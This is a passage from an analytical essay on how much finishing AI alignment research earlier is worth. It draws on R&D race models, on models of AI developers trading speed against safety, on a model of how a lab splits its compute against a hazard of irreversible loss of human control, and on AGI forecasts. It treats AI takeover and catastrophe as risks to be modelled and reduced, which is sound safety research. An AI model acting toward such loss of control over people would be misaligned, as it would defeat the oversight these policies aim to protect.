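In a field of 100 people, an extra researcher-year is worth 0.06 points now but, as judged today, only about 0.005 points in year ten, because by then either alignment will probably have been solved or the deadline will have passed. With a known W, the extra researcher-year was worth the same at any time before completion.

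A memoryless race can therefore fit an unknown work requirement, but not a known one. In *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, Reinganum (1982) assumes that firms accumulate knowledge and that the amount they need is exponentially distributed. If they have not yet succeeded, the next unit of knowledge is as likely to bring success as any earlier unit was. Past work counts towards a fixed total, but a firm cannot learn from its failure so far how much work remains.

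This belief is much narrower than Cotton-Barratt's, though Reinganum called it extremely "diffuse". If W has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1,000 researcher-years, there is a 70% chance that it lies between about 256 and 2,560. That is more than twice the probability that Cotton-Barratt's condition allows for a range spanning a factor of ten. People who use the formula *a* / (*a* + *c*) are therefore claiming to know the size of the problem fairly well.

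In Doraszelski's (2003) *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, a firm's chance of success depends on both its current effort and its accumulated knowledge. The memoryless race is the special case in which accumulated knowledge has no effect. The model also allows knowledge to decay, since firms lose some of what they have learned when staff leave.

Decay could matter a great deal to a field that needs a fixed amount of knowledge. If the 100 researchers in the first example lose 5% of what they know each year, they will finish in 13.9 years instead of ten. If they lose 10%, they will never finish, because they will eventually forget as fast as they learn. Alignment results may decay if new kinds of AI system make them obsolete.

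### Projects with several stages

Dividing the research into stages connects the memoryless race to the basic model. Suppose the researchers must complete several memoryless stages in order, and the total expected time stays at ten years. With more stages, quick ones tend to offset slow ones, so the completion date becomes easier to predict. Benson-Tilsen's forty-year plan used ten such stages. In the table, the deadline's hazard rate stays at 15% a year.

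| Number of stages | Standard deviation of completion date | Chance of finishing within 2 years | Chance of being in time | Value of a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 18% | 40% | 0.50 points |
| 2 | 7.1 | 6% | 33% | 0.41 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 0.9% | 28% | 0.35 |
| 10 | 3.2 | below 0.01% | 25% | 0.31 |
| 100 | 1.0 | almost zero | 23% | 0.28 |
| Known date | 0 | 0 | 22% | 0.28 |

In the memoryless race, much of the chance of finishing alignment before the deadline comes from very early success, which is almost impossible if the research has ten stages. The figures near the bottom of the table therefore apply to anyone who thinks alignment needs a long series of discoveries, even if they agree that it will take ten years on average.

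Each completed stage raises the chance of finishing in time by more than the one before. In the four-stage case, completing the first stage raises it from 28% to 38%, and completing the last raises it from 73% to 100%, provided the deadline has not yet come. Grossman and Shapiro found the same pattern for a firm with equally difficult tasks to do in sequence. The firm should work harder after completing each one.

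Stages cannot represent all the uncertainty about W, however. With equal stages, the standard deviation of the completion time is never larger than its mean, but for the log-uniform distribution between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years, the standard deviation is about 1.6 times the mean. A model of alignment probably needs both stages and uncertainty about how many there are.

### Being ahead or behind

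When a race has stages, competitors can see who is ahead and adjust their effort. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) models two firms that must each complete two equally difficult stages, with each firm knowing the other's progress. The leader works harder than the follower. If the follower catches up, both work harder than before, because the former leader now has more to lose and the former follower has more to win.

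They could not prove how firms respond when one first takes the lead, so they simulated the race with many settings. The leader usually sped up, and the follower slowed down or quit. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) likewise found that the leader works harder and that efforts rise as the gap narrows.

A lead can also end the competition. Fudenberg and colleagues studied a race in which experience improves a firm's chances and a late starter can never overtake. If the project cannot be profitable for two competing firms, the later one drops out, however small the head start. Competition can return if a lucky discovery lets the follower jump ahead, or if firms see each other's progress only after a delay. In Harris and Vickers's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

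Doraszelski disagreed that followers generally give way. In his model, a firm with a lot of knowledge can reduce its effort a little because its past work is still improving its chances, so the follower eventually works harder than the leader. He pointed to the Human Genome Project, which moved its target from 2005 to 2003 after a private company, Celera Genomics, challenged it. In Choi's (1991) *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, firms do not know how hard the project is, so a rival's breakthrough is also partly good news for a follower because it suggests that the problem is easier than the follower feared.

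These models make different predictions about followers, but several predict that firms compete hard when they are close. A laboratory experiment in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) supports this. Participants played patent races in pairs, and average effort was highest when they were tied. In Doraszelski's model, by contrast, total spending does not always peak when the firms are level.

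For alignment, these results are mainly relevant to when the deadline arrives. If several AI companies are nearly level, each is likely to spend more, and AI will become dangerous sooner. A breakthrough at one company could slow the others by discouraging them, or speed them up by showing what is possible.

### A prize that everyone shares

In a patent race, firms compete for a prize that only one can win. Alignment researchers are instead racing against a deadline, the date when an AI company first builds a dangerous system. The companies are racing one another and may have no wish to beat the researchers.

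Patent-race models can therefore explain how the deadline T arises. In their closing remarks, Kamien and Schwartz suggested deriving the date of the first rival success from the number of rivals and the uncertainty each faces. Suppose five companies could each reach the dangerous level around year 8, and their arrival times follow independent bell curves with a standard deviation of three years. The first would get there in year 4.5 on average, with a standard deviation of two years. Companies that share methods and suppliers would not be independent, so the average first arrival would be later than year 4.5. Even so, a forecast for one company puts the deadline too late if others are close behind.

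The alignment researchers also share their prize, because if one group solves the problem, everyone survives, including those who did nothing. Reinganum's model can represent this because it lets a firm that comes second collect a reward. The model also has an end date, which she called "Doomsday", after which nobody can win anything.

When only the winner is paid, effort rises as Doomsday approaches. Early on, a success is worth less than the full prize because the firm might have won later anyway. On the last day, the firm has no later chance to win, so a success is worth the full prize. The strategies depend only on the date, not on how much a firm has learned, because success is memoryless.

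When all firms receive the full reward no matter which one succeeds, each has an incentive to let the others do the work. They still do some, because it's possible that nobody will succeed before Doomsday. The table uses Reinganum's formulas to give the combined hazard rate of success for all the groups twenty years before Doomsday. It assumes a zero interest rate and groups that would each reach a 10% yearly hazard rate on the last day.

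| Who is rewarded | Two groups | Ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| Only the winner | 14% a year | 95% a year |
| Everyone | 5% a year | 5% a year |

With a shared prize, going from two groups to ten does not increase the total research in this case, because each of the ten does a fifth as much as each of the two did. Real alignment researchers also work for salaries, reputation and the satisfaction of helping, so they will not reduce their effort this much. But the calculation is a reason to expect too little alignment research, whereas patent races tend to produce too much research. Grossman and Shapiro noted that if the winner's reward equals the benefit to society, competing firms spend more than is socially best.

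Money from governments or donors could correct the shortage. A prize for the first group to solve alignment would also help, though the judges would need to recognize a solution, and competing groups might keep useful results from one another.

### Races between AI developers

A few models let AI developers choose between speed and safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman proposed an early one in 2013. Currie's unfinished thesis, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026), describes and adapts its rules. Each team starts with some level of capability and can improve its position by taking less care with safety. The team with the best combined score wins. The enmity between teams determines how much worse losing is than winning.

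Suppose safety runs from 0 to 1 and equals the chance that the winner's AI does not cause a catastrophe. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the loser, where *e* is the enmity, and a catastrophe is worth zero to both. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*, the follower must cut its safety to just below *s* − Δ to win. It will do so if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

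The leader can therefore be no safer than Δ/*e* without losing the race. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 and the chance of catastrophe is 60%. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity reduces that chance to 20%. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe.

Knowing more about rivals can make such a race more dangerous. Suppose two teams each have a capability between 0 and 0.5, with all values equally likely, and the loser gets nothing. If neither team knows either capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.25. If both teams know both capabilities, the average safety level falls to 0.17, because the leader can choose only as much safety as its lead allows. The chance of catastrophe rises from 75% to 83%.

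Currie replaced the fixed prize with economic growth. Using more AI makes people richer but raises the risk of extinction, and the winner decides how much to use. The leader uses just enough AI to make overtaking unattractive. As people grow richer, they become less willing to risk their lives for more money, so the follower eventually gives up.

In one of his examples, each unit of AI use adds 10% to growth and 1% to the risk, and the loser ends up 30% poorer than the winner. With a lead of 3.6 units, the leader chooses what would be best for everyone. With half that lead, it uses 139 units instead of 40. By Currie's formula, the chance of survival is then 25% instead of 67%. (The draft prints these as 0.25% and 0.67%, apparently by mistake.)

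Making AI more dangerous can improve the outcome in Currie's model because it deters the follower. With the smaller lead, raising the risk from 1% to 3% per unit would cut AI use to about 8 units and raise the chance of survival to 79%. This assumes both teams know the true risk, which is unrealistic for AI. The danger would not deter a team that underestimates it.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, June 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. In the model, dividing the same total resources among more firms increases the industry's speed and the risk of doom once AGI arrives.

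A simpler calculation suggests why. Suppose a firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total spending on speed, and the chance that its AI is safe is proportional to its own spending on safety. Losers get nothing. A single firm would put all its money into safety, because it would be sure to win. Two firms would each put a third of their money into speed, and five firms would each put in 44%.

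Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found a critical number of firms, above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm in Kamien and Schwartz's model would never start such a project, but an AI company might, presumably because staying out would not protect it from a rival's AI. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. In some circumstances, mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public developer would improve the outcome.

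These models treat safety as a matter of degree and have no completion date, so they do not give a value for finishing alignment a month earlier. But if fiercer competition delays completion as well as hastening the deadline, it lowers *a* and raises *c*. Suppose *a* falls from 10% to 8% a year and *c* rises from 15% to 20%. The chance that alignment comes first falls from 40% to 29%, but the value of a month's head start falls only from 0.50 to 0.48 percentage points. In the memoryless race, then, someone unsure how fiercely AI companies will compete should be much less certain about the overall risk than about the value of a month.

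## Models that choose how much safety work to do and when

Most of the models so far take the amount of safety research as given. But a funder, company or government can choose that amount, usually without knowing when the deadline will fall. Cotton-Barratt argued in 2015 that they should give extra weight to early deadlines, because if the deadline comes early, researchers will have done less work and each additional piece will matter more.

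The argument depends on diminishing returns. Under the earlier prior for W, every doubling of total work adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. A field that has done 500 researcher-years of work, employs 100 people and grows by 20% a year will have done about 1,300 researcher-years if the deadline comes in five years, and about 21,000 if it comes in 20. An extra researcher-year now is worth about 16 times as much with the earlier deadline as with the later one, so someone who thinks the later deadline is ten times as likely should still plan mainly for the earlier one.

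Someone who is certain that W is around 20,000 researcher-years should plan only for the later deadline, because the field cannot finish that much work in five years.

Work that builds up the field also does better under late deadlines. If a researcher spends the next year training one person, who then works until the deadline, that year is worth only about 3.4 times as much under the early deadline as under the late one. If an effort makes the whole field 1% larger from now on, including its future growth, it is worth more under the late deadline, because nearly all of the field's work is still to come.

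A funder can also save money to spend later. At 5% interest, savings buy 5% more research next year, but if the deadline has a hazard rate of 10% a year, there is almost a 10% chance that it arrives before the money is spent. Saving then makes sense only if money will buy much more useful research later, for example because AI assistants have made researchers more productive, or if the field cannot yet use the money well.

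### Dividing a laboratory's chips

In a set of papers from late 2026, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The model starts when AI can do all of the company's software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months, with 50% of computing power going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Total computing power doubles every six months whatever the company does.

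Capability, Q, rises from 0 to 1 at the rate

dQ/dt = φ(Q) × √(*x* × C),

where C is total computing power and *x* is the fraction of it on capability research. The factor φ(Q) is ten times as large at the end as at the start, because better models help to build their successors. Most of the progress therefore comes late, and Q reaches one half only after about 15 months. Because of the square root, and because a slower laboratory reaches each level with more chips, halving *x* delays the end by only about four months.

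Safety knowledge, Z, starts at zero and grows each month at the rate

dZ/dt = 0.086 × η × (½ + ½ × √(*y*/0.05)),

where *y* is the fraction of chips on safety research. The productivity of that research, η, equals 1 at the value Gan fitted to his scenario. Half of the usual learning needs no chips of its own, since engineers also learn from studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so moving every chip into safety research makes knowledge grow only 2.7 times as fast.

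The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard rate is

hazard = (A(Q) + B(Q) × dQ/dt) × e^(−Z).

A(Q) is the danger of using a model of capability Q, which adds up for as long as the model stays in use. B(Q) is the danger of training a stronger model, which depends on how far capability advances, not on how long that takes. Knowledge, Z, reduces both dangers in the same proportion, halving them with every additional 0.69 of Z. A year of safety research at the usual 5% share reduces later hazards to 36% of what they would have been.

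Three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months, when models are strongest and improving fastest.

### How a risk ceiling becomes a work requirement

These equations don't fix the amount of safety work, but a government cap on the hazard does. In Gan's scenario, the cap is about 4.9% a month for three companies combined. The government also wants to stay ahead of a foreign rival, so it lets the laboratory reach each level of capability at most 12 months late. This gives the laboratory 30 months to reach the final level.

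Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month just from being in use, which means an average wait of about 11 days for a catastrophe. Dividing that by the cap gives the factor of 57 mentioned earlier. To obey the cap, the laboratory therefore needs

e^(−Z) ≤ 1/57, or Z ≥ ln 57 ≈ 4.05.

This is about 5.8 halvings of the hazard, which corresponds to W in the basic model. If every chip goes to safety research and η is 1, each halving takes 2.9 months, which gives the minimum of 17.2 months found earlier. If η is below 0.57, no plan can satisfy both the cap and the time limit.

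Missing Gan's time limit gives the rival a chance to take the lead, but does not itself cause a catastrophe. Gan does not model the rival's behavior. The 30 months are therefore a limit that a government chooses for strategic reasons, not a deadline in the basic model's sense.

The requirement also depends, but only logarithmically, on how much danger people will accept. If the cap is halved, the laboratory must halve the hazard once more, which takes at least 2.9 months of research. If the final model were ten times as dangerous, the laboratory would need about ten more months. People could therefore be very wrong about the danger and still have a useful estimate of the work.

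That conclusion assumes that a month of research at a given effort always removes the same percentage of the remaining hazard. If researchers fix the easy problems first, the sixth halving will take longer than the first. Some of the hazard may also be of a kind that current research does not reduce. If a tenth of the final model's hazard were of this kind, that tenth would stay at 0.28 a month, almost six times the cap, no matter how long researchers worked on the rest.

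### What the 8% and the 75% assume

In Gan's paper, the chance of catastrophe is 8% under one plan and 75% at full speed. Under the plan, the laboratory spends the first year using all its chips for safety research and makes no progress on capability. By the end of that year it has four times as many chips, so it can follow the original 18-month path with 12.5% of them instead of 50%. It uses the rest for safety research, and customers get nothing until month 30.

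If η is at least 0.69, this plan satisfies both the cap and the time limit. At 0.69, the first year adds 1.96 to Z and the next 18 months add 2.78, for a total of 4.74. The plan needs more than 4.05 because the last steps of training are as dangerous as using the final model, so the hazard doubles and must be halved once more.

The 8% figure assumes that the productivity of safety research, η, is 0.69, while the 75% figure assumes it is 1. The table compares the two policies at the same productivity, with the full-speed figure for 0.69 calculated from Gan's equations.

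| Productivity of safety research, η | Full speed | A year of safety research first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | about 88% | 8% |
| 1 | 75% | 2% |

Measured this way, the plan reduces risk even more than Gan's headline comparison suggests, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services, including everything from the first two years. At η = 1, the plan of this type that keeps to the cap with the smallest loss to customers has only 7.5 months of pure safety research and leaves customers 39% of the chips afterwards. They lose 4.1% of the value of five years of services under this plan, which also leaves an 8% risk.

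All of these numbers rest on a few judgments in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post that proposes ways for the US government to slow AI development. The post gives 18 months for the full-speed period and a 75% chance of an AI takeover. It says a system of outside risk assessors might lower that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The post gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and expresses high uncertainty about how fast AI will improve and how hard alignment is.

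To estimate the productivity of safety research, Gan interpreted the fall from 75% to 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, with 5% of chips on safety research. He then chose the rate of learning that would produce that fall. This step is his own assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. If the fall in the example had been to 60% instead of 40%, the same method would put productivity at about 43% of Gan's value. At that productivity, the laboratory could not meet his cap within 30 months, even with every chip on safety research.

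The factor of 57 also depends on the scenario. Gan set the cap so that one way of obeying it would take exactly the 12 extra months available when η is 1. When he stretched the full-speed period from 18 months to 36 and adjusted the rest to match, the final model's hazard became about 254 times the cap, which would take eight halvings to bring down to the cap. The laboratory would then have 48 months, so the lowest workable productivity fell slightly, from 0.57 to 0.50.

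Gan also repeated the calculation with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%. The lowest workable values of η stayed the same, because he lowered the cap in proportion to the risk.

The assumption that early research still protects against later models matters more. If half the knowledge were lost between the weakest and strongest models, the plan would need an η of about 1.07, so it would fail at Gan's fitted value. The low risk figures therefore deserve little trust if alignment methods are likely to stop working on much stronger systems.

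### When to stop and learn

A government that can afford only one pause has to choose when to use it. Gan works out the value of a short pause by comparing the danger that new knowledge removes later with the danger of keeping the current model in use meanwhile:

value of a month = (rate of learning) × (hazard still to come) − (current hazard from use).

The remaining hazard is a sum over the months left. At the start it is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% risk of catastrophe (1 − e^(−1.386) = 0.75). With the usual 5% of chips on safety research, pausing for a month at the start reduces this hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points.

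A pause becomes less valuable as the laboratory advances, and after month 15.9 it does more harm than good. By then the laboratory's current AI system is itself dangerous, and less danger remains for new knowledge to prevent. In the basic model, by contrast, a delay never increases the risk as long as alignment research continues.

AI Futures Project, by contrast, argues that slowing down is most useful late in the period, when progress is most dangerous and AI systems can help with alignment and government. Larsen and colleagues, Carlsmith and Bostrom also favor saving most of the delay until AI is quite capable. Gan tested this idea by letting safety research become more productive as AI improved and letting earlier knowledge lose value. The table shows the results for a 12-month pause that moves the chips from capability research to safety research.

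| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only if both changes occur, and even then it lowers the risk by 3 percentage points. This weakens the case for late pauses less than it seems to, because Gan's month 0 is the point at which AI can already do all of a company's software engineering. Even an early pause in his model would come after AI has become a powerful research assistant. His results are an argument against waiting until the last few months before AI surpasses experts.

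Slowing down can also increase the risk if safety research achieves little. One of AI Futures Project's proposals would make companies reserve minimum shares of their chips for customers and for safety research. Gan's version leaves 7.7% for capability research and gives 25% to safety. At η = 1, it lowers the risk from 75% to about 16%. If safety research had no effect, the same rule would raise the risk by 5 percentage points, because the laboratory would spend longer using models it had not made safer.

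A cap on the hazard can do more damage if safety research is less productive. Suppose it is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, but the full-speed risk is still 75%. In his simulation, a company that slows down just enough to obey the cap arrives more than four years late, and the risk rises to 95%. The monthly danger stays low but lasts for so many months that the total risk is higher. A government using such a cap would also need a limit on total risk, or at least some evidence that safety research was working.

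### Who gives up the chips

Few governments or companies would accept 30 months without customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers a more modest policy that limits how much service customers can lose. In his main case, they lose the equivalent of about two months of average service over the 18-month period. He asks whether the chips for extra safety research should come from customers or from capability research.

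If the chips come from customers alone, this budget is enough to raise the safety share from 5% to 14.8% throughout the period, which makes knowledge grow about 36% faster. Doing more of the safety research early works better than keeping the share constant, because early knowledge protects against more of the later danger and because each chip becomes more valuable to customers as models improve. The best timing that Gan tested lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or to 14% if the full-speed risk is 25%.

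Chips taken from capability research reduce the hazard by 25% more, because slower progress also gives safety researchers more time before each new model. But customers then wait longer for better models. They may also wait longer for additional chips, because the laboratory no longer needs chips for capability research after the period ends.

The better source depends on how many of those chips customers can use. If they can use all of them, taking chips from customers is better because it reduces hazard by 0.084 for each unit of service lost, compared with 0.062 for taking them from capability research. If they can use none of them, capability research is the better source, reducing hazard by 0.111 per unit. The two sources are equally good when customers get 63.5% of the laboratory's chips after the period ends.

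This answer also depends on how much the laboratory spends on capability research to begin with. Gan cites Anthropic's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power went to something other than serving paying customers. If that share is typical, capability research should give up chips even if customers could use all the chips it frees. However, the size of the safety budget matters much more than where it comes from. In the main case, letting the government take chips from both capability research and customers, instead of only from customers, lowers the risk by less than one percentage point.

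The government would also have to check that the chips are used for safety research. AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to tell safety research from capability research, so it suggests making companies publish the code and results from their safety chips. A company that used those chips to improve its models would then also help its competitors. But companies might keep their best models and methods out of safety research to avoid revealing them, which could make the research less useful.

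In Gan's companion papers, voluntary restraint is difficult for both companies and countries. In the paper on prizes, Gan calculates that three competing laboratories finish in 18 months, whereas a common rule that served their joint interests would have them take 69 months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds that a pause agreed between two countries becomes harder to maintain as chips accumulate, because a country that cheats can catch up faster.

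### When waiting costs lives

Gan treats lost services as the downside of safety, while Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts lost years of life. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill them and reverse aging.

He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept their yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a probability *p* that it kills everyone, then lengthens the average life if

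(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *p* below about 97%. The result is much less striking if the medical benefits are smaller. If superintelligence would give people only 20 more years, the same calculation accepts a risk of up to 33%.

A risk of 97% would still be a poor reason to launch today if waiting could lower it. Bostrom therefore adds safety progress, so that *p* falls for as long as people wait, while some of them die of other causes each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly fall in *p* is greater than

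*m*₀ × (1 − *p*) − *m*₁,

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch. With his life expectancies, these are 2.5% and 0.07%. At a risk of 20%, people should therefore stop waiting once another year would lower the risk by less than about 1.9 percentage points.

The table applies this rule to a starting risk of 50%.

| Each year of safety work lowers the risk by | Best time to launch | Risk at launch |
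|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | Immediately | 50% |
| 5 percent | After 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10 percent | After 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20 percent | After 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50 percent | After 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90 percent | After 1.7 years | 1% |

The best delay is longest when safety work progresses moderately slowly, as Bostrom also found. If progress is fast, the launch is soon safe enough, and if it is very slow, waiting does not save enough lives to justify the deaths in the meantime. In Bostrom's calculations, the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow.

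Because of these deaths, delaying the deadline by a month is no longer as good as finishing alignment a month sooner. In the example with completion expected in year 10 and the deadline in year 8, either change reduces the risk by 0.61 percentage points. On Bostrom's view, the delay also gives each person about a 0.2% chance of dying before superintelligence arrives. Since superintelligence has only a 34% chance of going well in that example, this loss is equivalent to about 0.07 points, so the delay is still clearly worthwhile.

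Bostrom's conclusions depend on how strongly people prefer benefits that come sooner. This preference usually favors a later launch, because it makes centuries of extra life count for less. But if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, the same preference can favor an earlier launch, because waiting postpones the improvement.

The most important assumption is that only people already alive count. Bostrom leaves for later work the interests of future generations, who would never exist if humanity went extinct. In 2003 he argued that if their interests count too, even very long delays could be worthwhile to reduce the risk of extinction. On that view, the 0.07 points in the example shrink to almost zero, and a month of delay is again worth nearly as much as finishing a month earlier.

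## What forecasts and surveys say about the two dates

To apply these models, a funder needs a probability density for the deadline, which forecasters rarely publish. They usually publish a median, the date by which they think an event is 50% likely to have happened, and sometimes the dates for 25% and 75%. The average density between two of these dates is the difference in their probabilities divided by the time between them.

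The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert gave an even chance that it happens by 2050. Together these make a 40% chance by 2050, an average of 0.14 percentage points a month over 24 years. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, also gave 80%, but their median year was 2047, which averages 0.16 points a month.

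As of late October 2026, the median date on Metaculus for the first general AI system was November 8, 2030. This implies a 50% chance of arrival within about 48 months, or an average of 1.03 percentage points a month, about seven times the experts' figure. In June, the Metaculus median was February 2033, and the average was 0.63 points a month.

### From averages to the density at completion

These are averages up to the median, but the value of a speed-up depends on the probability density at the completion date. Forecasts that give more than one date come closer to providing that density.

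One of the milestones the AI Futures Project forecasts is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The new median implies that the probability rises by an average of about 1.9 percentage points a month from April 2026. In August his colleague Brendan Halstead gave the milestone a 60% chance by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

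In the group's newest forecast, from November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*) give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

| Forecast | Period | Probability in the period | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2026–2039 | 20 points | 0.13 points |
| | 2039–2050 | 20 | 0.15 |
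| | 2050–2065 | 20 | 0.11 |
| | 2065–2100 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | October 2026–March 2028 | 25 | 1.5 |
| | March 2028–November 2030 | 25 | 0.80 |
| | November 2030–October 2036 | 25 | 0.35 |
| AI Futures Project, Halstead, automated coder | August 2026–January 2030 | 60 | 1.5 |
| | January 2030–January 2035 | 20 | 0.33 |
| Lifland and colleagues, AI better than top experts | November 2026–December 2027 | 35–65 | 2.6–4.7 |

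(The experts' figures combine median answers to separate questions, so they may not match any one expert's beliefs.)

If research will be complete in 2033, a month is worth about 0.35 points under the Metaculus forecast for the deadline. That is a third of the average for months up to the forecast's median.

Halstead's model put the chance of an automated coder at 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered both figures by about ten points. About 20 points still fall between the two dates, so his adjustment barely changes the probability density over those five years or the value of a month for research that finishes in them.

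### Choosing between the forecasts

For a completion date in 2027, these forecasts put the value of a month between 0.13 and 4.7 points. Forecasters' past accuracy does little to narrow this range. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate in predicting 2025 progress. It also notes that someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still have long timelines because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters.

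Some evidence suggests that the institute's experts underestimate short-term AI progress. Their median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, the longest software task AI could complete 80% of the time would be one that takes a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR, an organization that tests AI systems, had already published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast mainly because of a METR report on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. In August, a speed-up as large as the one they inferred from the report had less than a 4% chance under the fastest of their own models. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without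 AI.

They used several methods to predict when that milestone would be reached, and the results ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The group published quickly and warned that its modeling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

Others who saw the same report were less convinced. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI does much worse on real work than such forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing.

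A reader can combine forecasts by taking the weighted average of a month's value under each. For research that finishes in January 2030, giving equal weight to the experts and to Metaculus gives a value of (0.13 + 0.80)/2, or about 0.47 points. If a new report then led the reader to shift a tenth of the weight from one to the other, the value would change by only 0.07 points.

### Which event each forecast describes

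None of these forecasts is for the model's deadline, the date on which unfinished alignment becomes catastrophic.

The institute's experts forecast when most of their panel would agree that a commercially available system outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of each occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A company could have a dangerous system in its own laboratory well before then.

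The Metaculus question also requires a public announcement. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the question, requires a single software system to reliably pass a two-hour conversation in text, images and audio with judges who are trying to catch it out. The system must also have enough robotic skill to assemble a complicated model car, though an AI could be dangerous without that skill.

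Metaculus forecasters expect a weaker form of general AI in September 2027 and superintelligence 28 months after that. Adding the two gives January 2030, ten months before the median forecast for the first general AI. Medians do not add exactly, and different people answered each question, but some forecasters may expect superintelligence before a robot can build the car.

Using the arrival of an automated coder as the deadline, by contrast, probably sets it too early, because an AI that can replace software engineers may still be unable to overpower anyone.

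Mowshowitz lists several other dates that people call timelines, including the date when AI takes over AI research, the point of no return (after which human decisions no longer matter), a visible takeover, and everyone's death. The point of no return most closely matches the model's deadline, but the research must finish earlier because a method takes time to put into use. If that takes six months, the research must be complete six months before that point.

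Someone who knew the gap between a forecast event and the deadline could shift the forecast by that amount. For example, if AI becomes dangerous two years before it meets the Metaculus criteria, the value of a month for research that finishes in January 2029 depends on the forecast for January 2031. That value is 0.35 points instead of 0.80.

A deliberate slowdown would also delay the deadline. The AI Futures Project now assumes in its forecasts that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone using them has to allow separately for laws and pauses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) found that the median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction might not delay development at all, but suppose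 there is a 50% chance that some policy delays it by two years.

If Halstead's forecast were for the deadline, the average density around January 2031 would be 0.33 points a month without the delay. With the delay, it would be the density forecast for January 2029, which is 1.5 points a month. The possibility of a delay therefore raises the value of a month for research that finishes in January 2031 from 0.33 to about 0.9 points, because a delay would move some of the probability of an earlier deadline to that date.

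### Using forecasts of catastrophe instead

The same survey avoids the need to guess how AGI relates to the deadline by asking directly about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In a scenario where AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. These experts therefore expect most of the risk to come long after AI reaches human level, and half of it after 2050.

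A catastrophe forecast also limits how much a month can be worth. Suppose the deadline is sharp and independent of the completion date, and finished research prevents catastrophe. For a catastrophe to happen around date *t*, the deadline must fall then, the research must be unfinished, and people must fail to survive by luck. The density of catastrophe is therefore

*u* × f_T(t) × P(S > t).

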